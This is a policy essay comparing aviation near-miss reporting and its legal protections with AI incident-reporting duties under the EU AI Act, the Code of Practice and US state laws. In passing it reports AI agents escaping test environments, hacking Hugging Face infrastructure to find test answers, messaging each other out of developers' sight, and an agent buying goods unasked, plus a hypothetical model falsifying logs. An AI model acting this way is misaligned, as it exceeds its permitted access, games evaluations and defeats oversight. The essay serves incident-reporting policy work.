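In 2011, the air traffic controller Fabian Hummel cleared two aircraft for take-off on crossing runways within 46 seconds. One crew saw the other aircraft, braked from 250 km/h about 550 metres before the crossing and stopped short of it. The other crew noticed nothing and flew on. Hummel later described the incident in *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023). Journalists were asking Skyguide's chief executive for interviews before anyone had filed the internal incident report. The authorities therefore had another source,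 so Article 16(6) would probably not have helped Hummel even if it had been in force. Safety investigators published their report in March 2012, and the prosecutor used it to bring charges in July 2014.

The first court acquitted Hummel because a controller could not fully control the working conditions at the time. The prosecutor appealed and asked for a suspended penalty of 18,000 Swiss francs, according to the appeal judgment, the Obergericht des Kantons Zürich's *SB170072* (2018). The appeal court accepted that the braking had endangered nobody, but it convicted Hummel because the danger would have been real if the crew had braked only on the controller's order, two seconds later. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in the final ruling, *6B_332/2019* (2019). It held that the offence requires a concrete danger arising from what actually happened, and that two aircraft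 moving towards each other near a runway crossing were only an abstract danger.

Hummel did not fully requalify as a tower controller until the end of 2021, more than ten years after the event. In the meantime, the airport and Skyguide made 21 changes, such as moving most calibration flights to the night and adding a second tower position at busy times. Those changes probably improved safety far more than the trial did.

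The 2012 case also depended on the difference between abstract and concrete danger. The controller told a light aircraft to continue its approach to one runway and, four seconds later, cleared an airliner to take off on the runway that crossed it. He then ordered the light aircraft to turn away. At their closest, the two aircraft were about 265 metres apart horizontally and 30 metres vertically, according to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's judgment *6B_427/2021* (2022). The court found an increased abstract danger but no concrete one.

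The district court that convicted this controller nevertheless considered it problematic to use safety interviews as evidence, even with the witness's later consent. In passages that Bärtschi quotes, it observed that crews have a reason to tell safety investigators that an event was dangerous, because this helps ensure that someone examines it. If a prosecutor questions them later, they can hardly change their account without losing credibility.

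The third controller was convicted, and the Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *TPF 2019 8* (2019) sets out the facts. A Ryanair crew asked to climb without giving its call sign. The controller cleared a different Ryanair flight, the first crew accepted the clearance as its own, and the controller did not react when that crew read the instruction back. Its aircraft climbed towards a TAP Air Portugal airliner until both crews received automatic instructions to take avoiding action. The two aircraft came within 1.5 kilometres horizontally and 198 metres vertically, when the rules required 9.26 kilometres or 305 metres. The controller received a suspended penalty of 60 daily units of 300 francs, according to the law firm VISCHER's *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019). Federal prosecutors had already punished the Ryanair pilot through a penal order, a conviction without a trial.

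Safety investigators classify events by severity to decide which ones deserve study, but here their report and classifications played a direct part in convicting the controller. According to Gurt, prosecutors based the original penal order on the investigators' report. The trial court then noted that the event met the EU definition of a serious incident in aviation, and treated this as a further sign of concrete danger. The investigators had put the event in ICAO's category A, for a serious risk of collision. In its later ruling on Hummel's case, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court explained that this rating had implied a near danger of collision. The classifications may not have been decisive, since the courts also relied on the distances and the automatic commands, and held that whether there was a concrete danger was a legal question for judges.

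VISCHER objected that the trial court had assessed the collision risk from the investigators' analysis alone, without appointing an expert. The firm also warned that the right against self-incrimination would mean little if people helped safety investigators and the findings then went straight to prosecutors.

Two cases against pilots suggest that this was not an isolated problem. In one, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation 13 days after safety investigators finished their final report, according to the Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *SK.2017.24* (2017). The other concerned a formation flight in which two aircraft touched wings and both pilots landed unhurt. The Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *CA.2021.5* (2021) records that prosecutors opened that investigation on the basis of the safety report. They also obtained all the safety investigators' files, according to a commentary by FFAC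 (2021), and the trial court held that it had to examine whether it could use them as evidence.

In all of these cases, the safety material known to have reached prosecutors came from investigators rather than from occurrence reports. Separate rules protect the two kinds of record. Regulation 376/2014 leaves the protection of investigation records to Regulation 996/2010, and Annex 19 leaves it to Annex 13. A law that protects only the initial report can therefore leave the reporter exposed to whatever a later investigation finds. An AI reporting law could easily have the same gap.

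It is hard to tell whether the prosecutions made people report less. BAZL, the Swiss aviation regulator, wrote in its 2018 safety report that the trials had called the open reporting culture into question, and Gurt found that uncertainty among Skyguide's staff had grown. Yet aviation notifications had risen for six years, and by 14% in 2018 alone, according to the annual report of the Swiss investigators (SUST). Drones explain part of that rise, and the figures end before the first final conviction in 2019. They also cannot show whether people were leaving more out of their reports.

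In 2019 Swiss aviation organisations formed a group to campaign for writing just culture into law. The government concluded in December 2022 that individual sectors could have their own rules on errors, so a law specific to aviation remained possible. In mid-2023 Hummel and Baumgartner still considered the outcome uncertain.

### Missing bodies and missing agreements with the courts

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), which covers 2015 to 2019, found that only a limited number of EU member states had designated the body that Article 16(12) requires to handle complaints about the protections. The Commission opened several infringement proceedings as a result. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew of such a body in their country, though this is a small sample.

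Only seven member states had any advance arrangement between their aviation and judicial authorities. The Commission blamed a lack of guidance and resources, and said the arrangements were "only facultative", or optional. But Article 15(4) says that states "shall ensure" cooperation through such arrangements. If the Commission regards them as optional, states have little reason to set them up quickly.

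Many companies seemed to have adopted internal just-culture rules, but the Commission could not establish whether companies followed these rules, and some workshop participants described cases that appeared to conflict with them. Personal data also occasionally reached the central repository through human error.

Still, the number of reports rose over the period, and the available information suggested that people used the repository's data strictly for safety. The Commission counted this among the regulation's greatest successes. But it is weaker evidence of protection than it may seem, because the Swiss prosecutors worked from investigation reports and did not need a database without names.

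Under Article 16(13), each member state had to report to the Commission again by 15 May 2024 on how it applies these protections, including what its designated body has done.

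## What AI laws now require when no harm has occurred

Suppose software in an emergency call centre ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, but the dispatcher notices and sends an ambulance without delay. A pilot or controller who caught a comparable error would often have to report it within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act will not require anyone to report the dispatcher's near miss, even after all the rules on such software apply.

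According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws since then. The EU and the American states mostly require reports of events that cause harm, but each also covers some events that hurt nobody.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

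Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident is "serious" only if it has led to at least one of four kinds of harm. The definition does not include incidents that "could have led to" harm, so it does not cover the misranked heart attack.

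A provider must report a serious incident immediately, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

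The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains how to apply these rules, never mentions near misses. It notes that the Act does not define the term "incident" on its own and "does not include reporting obligations for 'incidents'". The guidance gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents and malfunctions. Providers have to report these only if serious harm follows.

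Requiring reports only of serious harm fits poorly with the first purpose the Commission gives for the duty, which is to warn authorities early of harmful patterns. Under that rule, an authority will learn of a pattern only after it has hurt someone. The Commission favors a high threshold because authorities might otherwise receive reports that need no action from them. It gives this reason when discussing fundamental rights, where it would limit reporting to significant, large-scale interference.

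### Where the line between harm and no harm blurs

The draft counts some close calls as harm, because its definition of serious harm to health includes medical or surgical treatment needed to prevent a life-threatening illness or a lasting impairment. If the call centre's software had delayed the ambulance and surgeons had then saved the patient from permanent injury, the provider would probably have had to report the incident.

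A disruption of critical infrastructure can also be reportable before anyone is hurt. The Commission would treat it as serious if, for example, it might result in an imminent threat to life. The disruption must also be irreversible, for example because it destroys specialised equipment that is hard to replace. A blackout that engineers fully repair overnight would not meet that condition, however dangerous it was. If the provider can't yet tell after two days whether the damage is permanent, the Commission wants an initial report anyway.

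Under the Act, a provider must report harm that its AI system was reasonably likely to have caused, even without proof that it did. The Act does not require a report when somebody prevented the injury.

In its draft, the Commission interprets Article 73 as covering a widespread infringement only if the event is also a serious incident. On this reading, harm must have occurred, even though the definition of a widespread infringement includes unlawful acts that are only "likely to harm" the collective interests of individuals.

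Other EU laws already require reports of potential harm, and some cover AI failures. Under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, operators of essential services must report any incident that has caused or could cause severe operational disruption. They must give an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive also covers incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services. If a provider of an Annex III system is subject to an equivalent reporting duty, Article 73 of the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

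An AI failure that nearly blacked out a city might therefore be reportable under NIS2 but not under the AI Act. NIS2 still requires an event that compromised data or services, so a bad AI recommendation that an engineer rejected would probably not qualify.

Medical devices are a closer parallel to aviation. The EU's 2017 regulation on them defines a "serious incident" as an event that led, or might have led, to death or a serious deterioration in health, while the AI Act's definition leaves out events that caused no harm. Article 73 of the AI Act leaves AI medical devices to the 2017 regulation, except for breaches of fundamental rights.

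### An unfinished guide and a postponed duty

The guidance still appears to be a draft. Article 73(7), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*, gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue it. The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It later promised the guidance "in the course of 2026", in a notice that the European Office of Cyprus reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, still listed it as a draft in August 2026. The draft has placeholders where some examples should be, so a final version could differ. But it could hardly add a general duty to report near misses, because guidance cannot change Article 3(49).

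In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act. It postponed the main high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard on high-risk systems by October 2026.

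The Omnibus postponed three sections of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* therefore gives its date as 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk were among those postponed, so for now Article 73 seems to have nothing to apply to. Latvijas Banka gives the December 2027 and August 2028 dates for the reporting duty, and a provider would sensibly plan for those.

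Many older systems will be exempt even after the high-risk rules take effect. The rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and new copies of the same model are also exempt. A bank could use credit-scoring software released in 2027 for years without its provider having to report anything under Article 73. Older systems intended for public authorities, which would include many emergency call centres, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

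### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A separate duty already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55(1)(c) requires these providers to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay, but it sets no deadline in days.

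Article 55 also uses the definition in Article 3(49), which does not quite fit because it describes incidents involving AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns the models on which companies build those systems. The Commission's draft on Article 73 leaves this problem to separate guidelines and to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that model providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

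The Code's ninth safety commitment supplies deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a model's copying itself out
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

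The cybersecurity category is the important one here because it can require a report when no one has been hurt. If thieves copied a model's weights, for example, a signatory would have five days to report it. Under the Code, signatories should also include any patterns that seem connected with a serious incident, such as data on near misses, but only after a serious incident has happened. The Code is less binding than a statute, since the European Union notes in the Omnibus that codes of practice have "limited legal effect".

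In 2026, OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about a borderline case. Researchers outside the company had found that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, making about 18,000 posts and using the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI called this misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted against their developer's intentions. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm.

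Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which obligation the report was meant to meet. TNW points out that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour without concrete consequences. The Commission would not disclose when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether it came without undue delay. The events took place in the spring, and OpenAI confirmed them publicly only on 5 September. The case shows that a company may report a harmless event even when its duty to do so is doubtful. But OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company spoke publicly, and because others had uncovered the events, the report is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if nobody else had noticed.

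In a second case, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. They broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. This was more than a near miss, because the models compromised another company's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office and the public.

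Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident is disputed. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market and that Article 55(1)(c) is tied to market access. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. If a released model also took part, Article 55 might apply through that model. Article 2(6), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), separately exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

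The Commission is examining the question. In October 2026 it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was questioning the two companies. If the exemption for testing holds, the gap would be especially large for near misses. Developers test models partly to find dangerous behaviour before release, so many of the most informative near misses probably happen during testing.

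### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
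- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The first three kinds of critical safety incident in California's law require harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if someone is hurt, whereas a signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the theft within five days even if nobody was.

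The fourth kind requires no harm. Suppose a model in ordinary use inside a company falsifies its activity logs to hide from engineers that it is copying files, but an engineer notices and shuts it down before any harm occurs. The developer might still have to report this, so the provision is a true near-miss duty, though a narrow one.

Under SB 53, developers must report a model's deceptive behaviour only if it meets three conditions. The model must deceive its own developer, so deceiving a customer is not enough. The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. It must also show a material increase in catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain routes to that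 outcome, such as expert help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. The developer first decides whether the increase was material, and two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same incident, such as a model falsifying a log.

The two OpenAI cases show how much depends on that judgement. Neither is known to have injured anyone or approached $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind could apply. The agents on the wiki exchanged messages where OpenAI was not looking, but that is not necessarily deception. The Hugging Face models were in an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking rather than to elicit deception, so the exclusion might not cover them. OpenAI could argue that neither case demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

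A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The shorter deadline can apply before anyone is harmed, but only if the event is already one of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

SB 53 also has a reporting duty that does not depend on any event. Every three months by default, large frontier developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is closer to reporting a hazard than a near miss, and it gives the state some information about models that the public cannot yet use.

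New York's legislature first passed a broader reporting rule. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have covered events such as the theft of model weights, the critical failure of safety controls, or a model acting without a user's request, even if no harm had occurred, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The state then revised the act to bring it closer to California's law. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 uses the term "critical safety incident" and seems to follow California's four kinds, so deception is probably the only event it covers when no harm has occurred. It shortens the deadline to 72 hours, the same time an airline has to notify its authority.

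Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two state laws, so it probably requires companies to report harmless events only on similarly narrow grounds. The main difference is that it requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, which might reveal some near misses that no company had to report.

The table compares the main duties with the aviation rules.

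| Law | Trigger | Who reports | Deadline | Harmless events? | Protection of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation, Regulation 376/2014 | Event that may represent a significant risk | Listed professionals, then their organisations | 72 hours for each step | Yes | Authorities and employers may use it only for safety, with exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act serious incident | Provider; deployer must inform the provider | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | Confidentiality, but no bar on use in enforcement |
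| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Serious incident; the Code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Some security breaches | Confidentiality; filing is no admission of wrongdoing |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers; in New York, only large ones | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Only deception of the developer | California exempts reports from public-records requests |

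Under the Commission's reporting template for models with systemic risk, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This protection is much weaker than the aviation rule because the AI Office may still use what it learns to pursue a breach. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The state laws protect some employees who raise concerns, but not the company's report.

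### The OECD's word for a near miss

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the term "AI hazard" for the harmless events that these laws leave out. Under definitions it published in May 2024, an AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an "AI incident", which is an event where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. If the harm is serious, the event is a "serious AI incident".

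An OECD "AI hazard" can be an event, unlike a hazard in aviation, so the term covers both the misranking of the heart attack and the software flaw that caused it.

The OECD's definitions impose no duties. The Commission says in its draft that reporting under the AI Act should align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible", and Article 3(49) closely resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. But the Act has no counterpart to the OECD's AI hazard, and it leaves out ordinary AI incidents, in which the harm is real but not serious. A provider therefore has to judge how serious the harm was before it knows whether it must report, and *AI Act Incident Notification* identifies the lack of a uniform way to make that judgment as a problem at this first stage.

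### AI inside certified aircraft

AI built into a certified aircraft already falls under a near-miss duty, because the AI Act leaves such products largely to aviation law. Section B of Annex I lists sectors with their own safety regimes, including aviation, motor vehicles and marine equipment. The Commission states in its draft that AI embedded in these products does not fall under Article 73. The Omnibus kept this arrangement in a new version of Article 2(2), which applies only a handful of the Act's articles, not including Article 73, to high-risk AI in Section B products.

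When the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components under the 2018 civil aviation regulation, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Omnibus extended this duty to further parts of the aviation regulation. The duty does not cover incident reporting.

The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B as well, but required the Commission to write requirements reflecting Article 73 into the machinery regulation by August 2028. The most likely reason for treating aviation differently is that it already had a broader reporting duty and did not need a narrower one.

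Under Regulation 376/2014, a captain whose AI landing aid picked out the wrong runway would have to report the event if it met the usual two conditions, even if the crew corrected the error in time. The manufacturer's design staff could have their own duty to report, because the entry on unsafe design defects is broad enough to cover software.

The exemption depends on the product rather than the industry. An airline's recruitment software is not part of an aircraft, so Article 73 will cover it as it will any other employer's. If the software rejected a pilot because of her ethnicity and a manager caught the mistake before anyone acted on it, the provider would not have to report it.

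## Three views of what AI law should take from aviation

People who want AI law to draw on aviation disagree about cases like the misranked heart attack. Some would require the software's provider to report it, much as a captain must report a runway incursion even without a collision. Others would make reporting such cases voluntary, protect whoever reports them, and require reports only of serious harm. A third group would require a report only if the patient had been harmed, and would create no system for reporting near misses. Each group can find some support in aviation, because the EU requires near-miss reports, the best-known American system is voluntary, and the international rules began with accidents.

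### A legal duty that reaches near misses

Dixon and Frase (2025), writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), make the fullest case for a reporting duty. In *AI Incidents*, they propose that the law require reports of both incidents and near misses. They use the OECD's definition of an incident, and their near misses include both cases in which harm was avoided by luck and cases in which someone or something prevented it. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are at the intersection.

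Dixon and Frase separate near misses from hazards, which the OECD groups together, because they want the law to treat the two differently. They think voluntary reporting is probably better for hazards, such as a flaw in a car's sign recognition that has not yet made it miss a sign. EU aviation law is stricter, because its mandatory reporting list includes some defects that have not yet affected a flight.

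Dixon and Frase mainly argue that a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome. If another vehicle had been crossing, the same software would have made the same mistake, and investigators would have wanted the same information about it. If the law requires a report only after a collision, whether anyone learns of the fault depends on the traffic that day. Dixon and Frase add that near misses can reveal new risks early and show what prevented the harm. In the call centre, for example, a report would show that an alert dispatcher was the last safeguard, which managers should know before they cut staff.

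In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) base their case for mandatory reporting on other industries. They found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government had moved from voluntary standards towards mandates in selected fields. AI mostly had incident databases that volunteers compiled from press coverage. One, the AI Incident Database, held 2,813 reports on 547 separate incidents in September 2023. A near miss that nobody outside the company noticed would rarely reach such a database.

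CSET again urged mandatory reporting in a later study, arguing that a surge in harmful incidents suggests current prevention may be falling short. Mitchell (2025) describes the study in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*.

Dixon and Frase propose a "hybrid" system that would combine mandatory reporting with a voluntary channel for events outside the mandate and a simpler one for the public. All reports would go to a body independent of the company. The form would cover the type of harm, the factors behind it, the number of people exposed and the safeguards already in place. The last item is close to the European aviation scheme's assessment of which barriers held. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate, because some facts may not be apparent when the first report arrives.

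The word "intercepted" is a problem in the proposal's definition of a near miss, which sets no minimum severity and covers harms that include breaches of intellectual property law. Many chatbots have filters that check their answers. Each time a filter blocks a passage that would have infringed copyright, the event arguably fits the definition, and a large provider could easily produce thousands of these a day. Dixon and Frase expect regulators to adapt their scheme to each sector, so a regulator could exclude such cases, but it would need something like the list of occurrences that the European Commission wrote for aviation.

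*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a trigger that needs no such list. Before deploying a frontier AI system, a provider would have to prepare a "national security case", in effect an argument that the system does not endanger national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. The provider would have to notify a government agency, which would then help amend the provider's safety and security procedures.

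If a company's safety case relied on the claim that a model cannot leave its test environment, an escape would be reportable even if the model did nothing harmful outside. This is an attractive way to define a near miss because it ties the reporting duty to the safeguards the company has relied on. But the company also writes the safety case, so a company that made only vague claims would have little to report.

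### A protected voluntary channel

Shrishak (2023), in *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, also wants near-miss reports, but would obtain them through incentives. Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, notes that information about AI incidents comes mainly from the media. Journalists usually hear of a failure after it has hurt someone, so a catalogue of their stories rarely shows how anyone prevented a serious incident. Developers, designers and deployers have this information, and Shrishak would encourage them to share it through a system based on aviation's "voluntary, confidential, and non-punitive approach".

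The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, would combine a channel of this kind with a legal duty to report. Its director of US AI governance, Caroline Jeanmarie, described the proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Companies would have to report high-consequence events, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They could report near misses and operational failures voluntarily. The compulsory part might also cover some near misses, because a threat need not have hurt anyone.

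Most of these proposals draw on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up the programme, but the space agency NASA receives the reports. According to the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and "any other person" may report actual or potential deficiencies.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report after mishearing a controller while flying in California. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Accascina took it as permission and briefly flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. The mistake caused no harm, but the same confusion could have done so on another day.

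Accascina trusted NASA because it had no power to punish anyone and no commercial stake in the event. NASA protected the pilot's identity, and a pilot who filed promptly received limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. A pilot who had entered the airspace on purpose presumably could not have relied on that immunity. NASA keeps the individual reports confidential, but its database and its safety bulletin, CALLBACK, are open to every pilot.

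EU law limits what an authority may do with a report. Under the American system, the regulator does not hold the confidential report, so pilots have less need to trust the regulator's restraint.

The number of reports in a voluntary system is hard to interpret. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times article that found near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled over a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people had reported more.

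Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim explain why an AI law might need a separate channel for learning. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, they review reporting in nine American industries and classify systems along seven dimensions:

- the goal, which may be learning or accountability
- who sends and who receives the reports
- whether the incidents concern safety, security or rights
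- how far the risk has materialised, from a hazard to actual harm
- whether the law compels reporting
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

The choice of goal affects most of the other design choices. Wei and Heim accept that one system could in theory serve both learning and accountability, but find that such systems are rare because the two goals often require opposing designs. A voluntary system that sends reports straight to a regulator will yield few lessons if companies expect the regulator to fine them. The longer version of their study suggests one system for learning, similar to Shrishak's, and another, open to citizens, that could lead to regulatory audits.

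They call ASRS the "gold standard" among voluntary systems run by a non-regulator. They also note that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, and that an agency like NASA is less tempted to do so. Their argument is persuasive about voluntary systems, but Regulation 376/2014 also protects compulsory reports, which suggests that reporting can be compulsory and still support learning.

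Several American groups have adapted ASRS to AI. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) recommends forms that allow as much information as possible but require as little as possible. Contributors could reveal their identity only to the database's staff. ARI argues that databases without legal guarantees of confidentiality mostly store incidents the media have already covered. The Federation of American Scientists would probably place a similar hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but does not regulate AI companies. Only government agencies would see the sensitive specifications of AI systems.

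The Linux Foundation's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange would instead give control to the participating organisations, with governments as "non-controlling observers". Accascina objects that the plan has no public body in NASA's role, and that companies could too easily treat embarrassment as a reason for secrecy. Accascina would prefer to keep individual reports confidential by default and make the lessons public.

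A reader of the article, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that the aviation model would transfer to AI at all. Pilots file reports partly because doing so gives them limited immunity, and Flores thought lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI providers the same after a summer of disclosures about models escaping their test environments. Flores also pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft stray whether or not its pilot reports it. AI regulators have no comparable way to detect incidents. When a firewall caught one of Alibaba's AI agents escaping, the company mentioned it only as an anecdote in a long technical paper, and the media did not notice for months. Accascina called this a very good point, but replied that a common record would be better than none.

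The objection about immunity is weaker if individual engineers receive the protection, as individual pilots do under ASRS. The objection about visibility is harder to answer. Pilots report their own mistakes partly because someone else may already know about them, and AI companies often don't have that worry.

### Duties limited to realised harm

The European Union is the most important holder of the third position, since its lawmakers defined a serious incident in the AI Act by harm that has already happened. The Commission's draft guidance is consistent with this position, as it raises the concern that authorities would receive reports needing no action. Commentators nearest to this position mostly argue for narrow duties rather than against near-miss reporting as such, but near misses are usually the first events a narrow duty excludes.

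Part of their case is about legal certainty. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the AI Act's definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined, which makes it hard for companies to build reporting procedures. Those terms at least refer to something that has happened. A duty to report events that "could have led to" serious harm would keep the same terms and also require companies to judge what might have followed. A company that risked a fine for judging wrongly would probably either report everything or call its lawyers each time. This argument has some force, but EU law already requires makers of medical devices to report events that might have led to death, so the uncertainty must be manageable in at least one field.

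A related worry is that too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends beginning with "a tightly defined set of harms" and warns that overly inclusive criteria in other fields have sometimes risked "drowning signal in noise". Bloomberg Government mentions an AI agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked for prices. That is a real mistake, and it might even point to a serious flaw in how agents interpret instructions, but an agency with ten thousand such reports could easily overlook one about a power station.

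Bommasani and colleagues intend the narrow scope as a starting point. The agency would regularly review the reports it received and widen the criteria if the existing ones missed important risks. Developers would have to report, and users could do so voluntarily. Aviation developed in roughly this order, since international rules on accident investigation came decades before the EU's duty to report lesser events. Repeating that sequence has a drawback, because aviation learned a great deal from crashes in the intervening decades.

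Reviewing reports also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA would spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports, but they think the benefits are likely to far exceed the costs. Companies would pay too. RSM, a consultancy, warns that even the AI Act's harm-based duty will have "operational consequences that extend far beyond compliance teams". A near-miss duty would presumably require more, because companies would have to detect failures that harmed no one and prompted no complaint.

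Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for developers and deployers and could collect unnecessary information. Thierer thinks disclosure mandates are well-intentioned but sometimes backfire, and would prefer "a more focused approach on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities". That approach could include some near misses, but it would rule out a general duty to report them.

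Thierer also warned that reporting could open companies to litigation. Jeanmarie replied that reporting would reduce that risk, because a company that took part in safety monitoring and acted on the lessons would have evidence that it behaved reasonably. They may both be right, because a report is evidence of care if the company then fixes the problem, but evidence that it knew of the danger if it does nothing.

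Some of the best reasons to doubt the comparison with aviation come from Wei and Heim, who support incident reporting. General-purpose AI can cause harms that traditional safety science did not anticipate, such as psychological manipulation or the loss of civil liberties. Wei and Heim compare it with agricultural pesticides because its uses are so varied. Information about harm from pesticides comes from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and most state governments. The few trained people who witness a near-collision between airliners know what they have seen, whereas a job applicant whom an AI system almost rejected for a bad reason would probably never find out.

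Publishing lessons can also be riskier in AI than in aviation. A detailed account of how someone nearly got past a model's safeguards might help the next person succeed, while an airline's explanation of how its crew misread a taxiway sign reveals little that could be misused. Wei and Heim similarly distinguish hazards, where sharing is critical for learning, from security vulnerabilities, where sharing carries risks.

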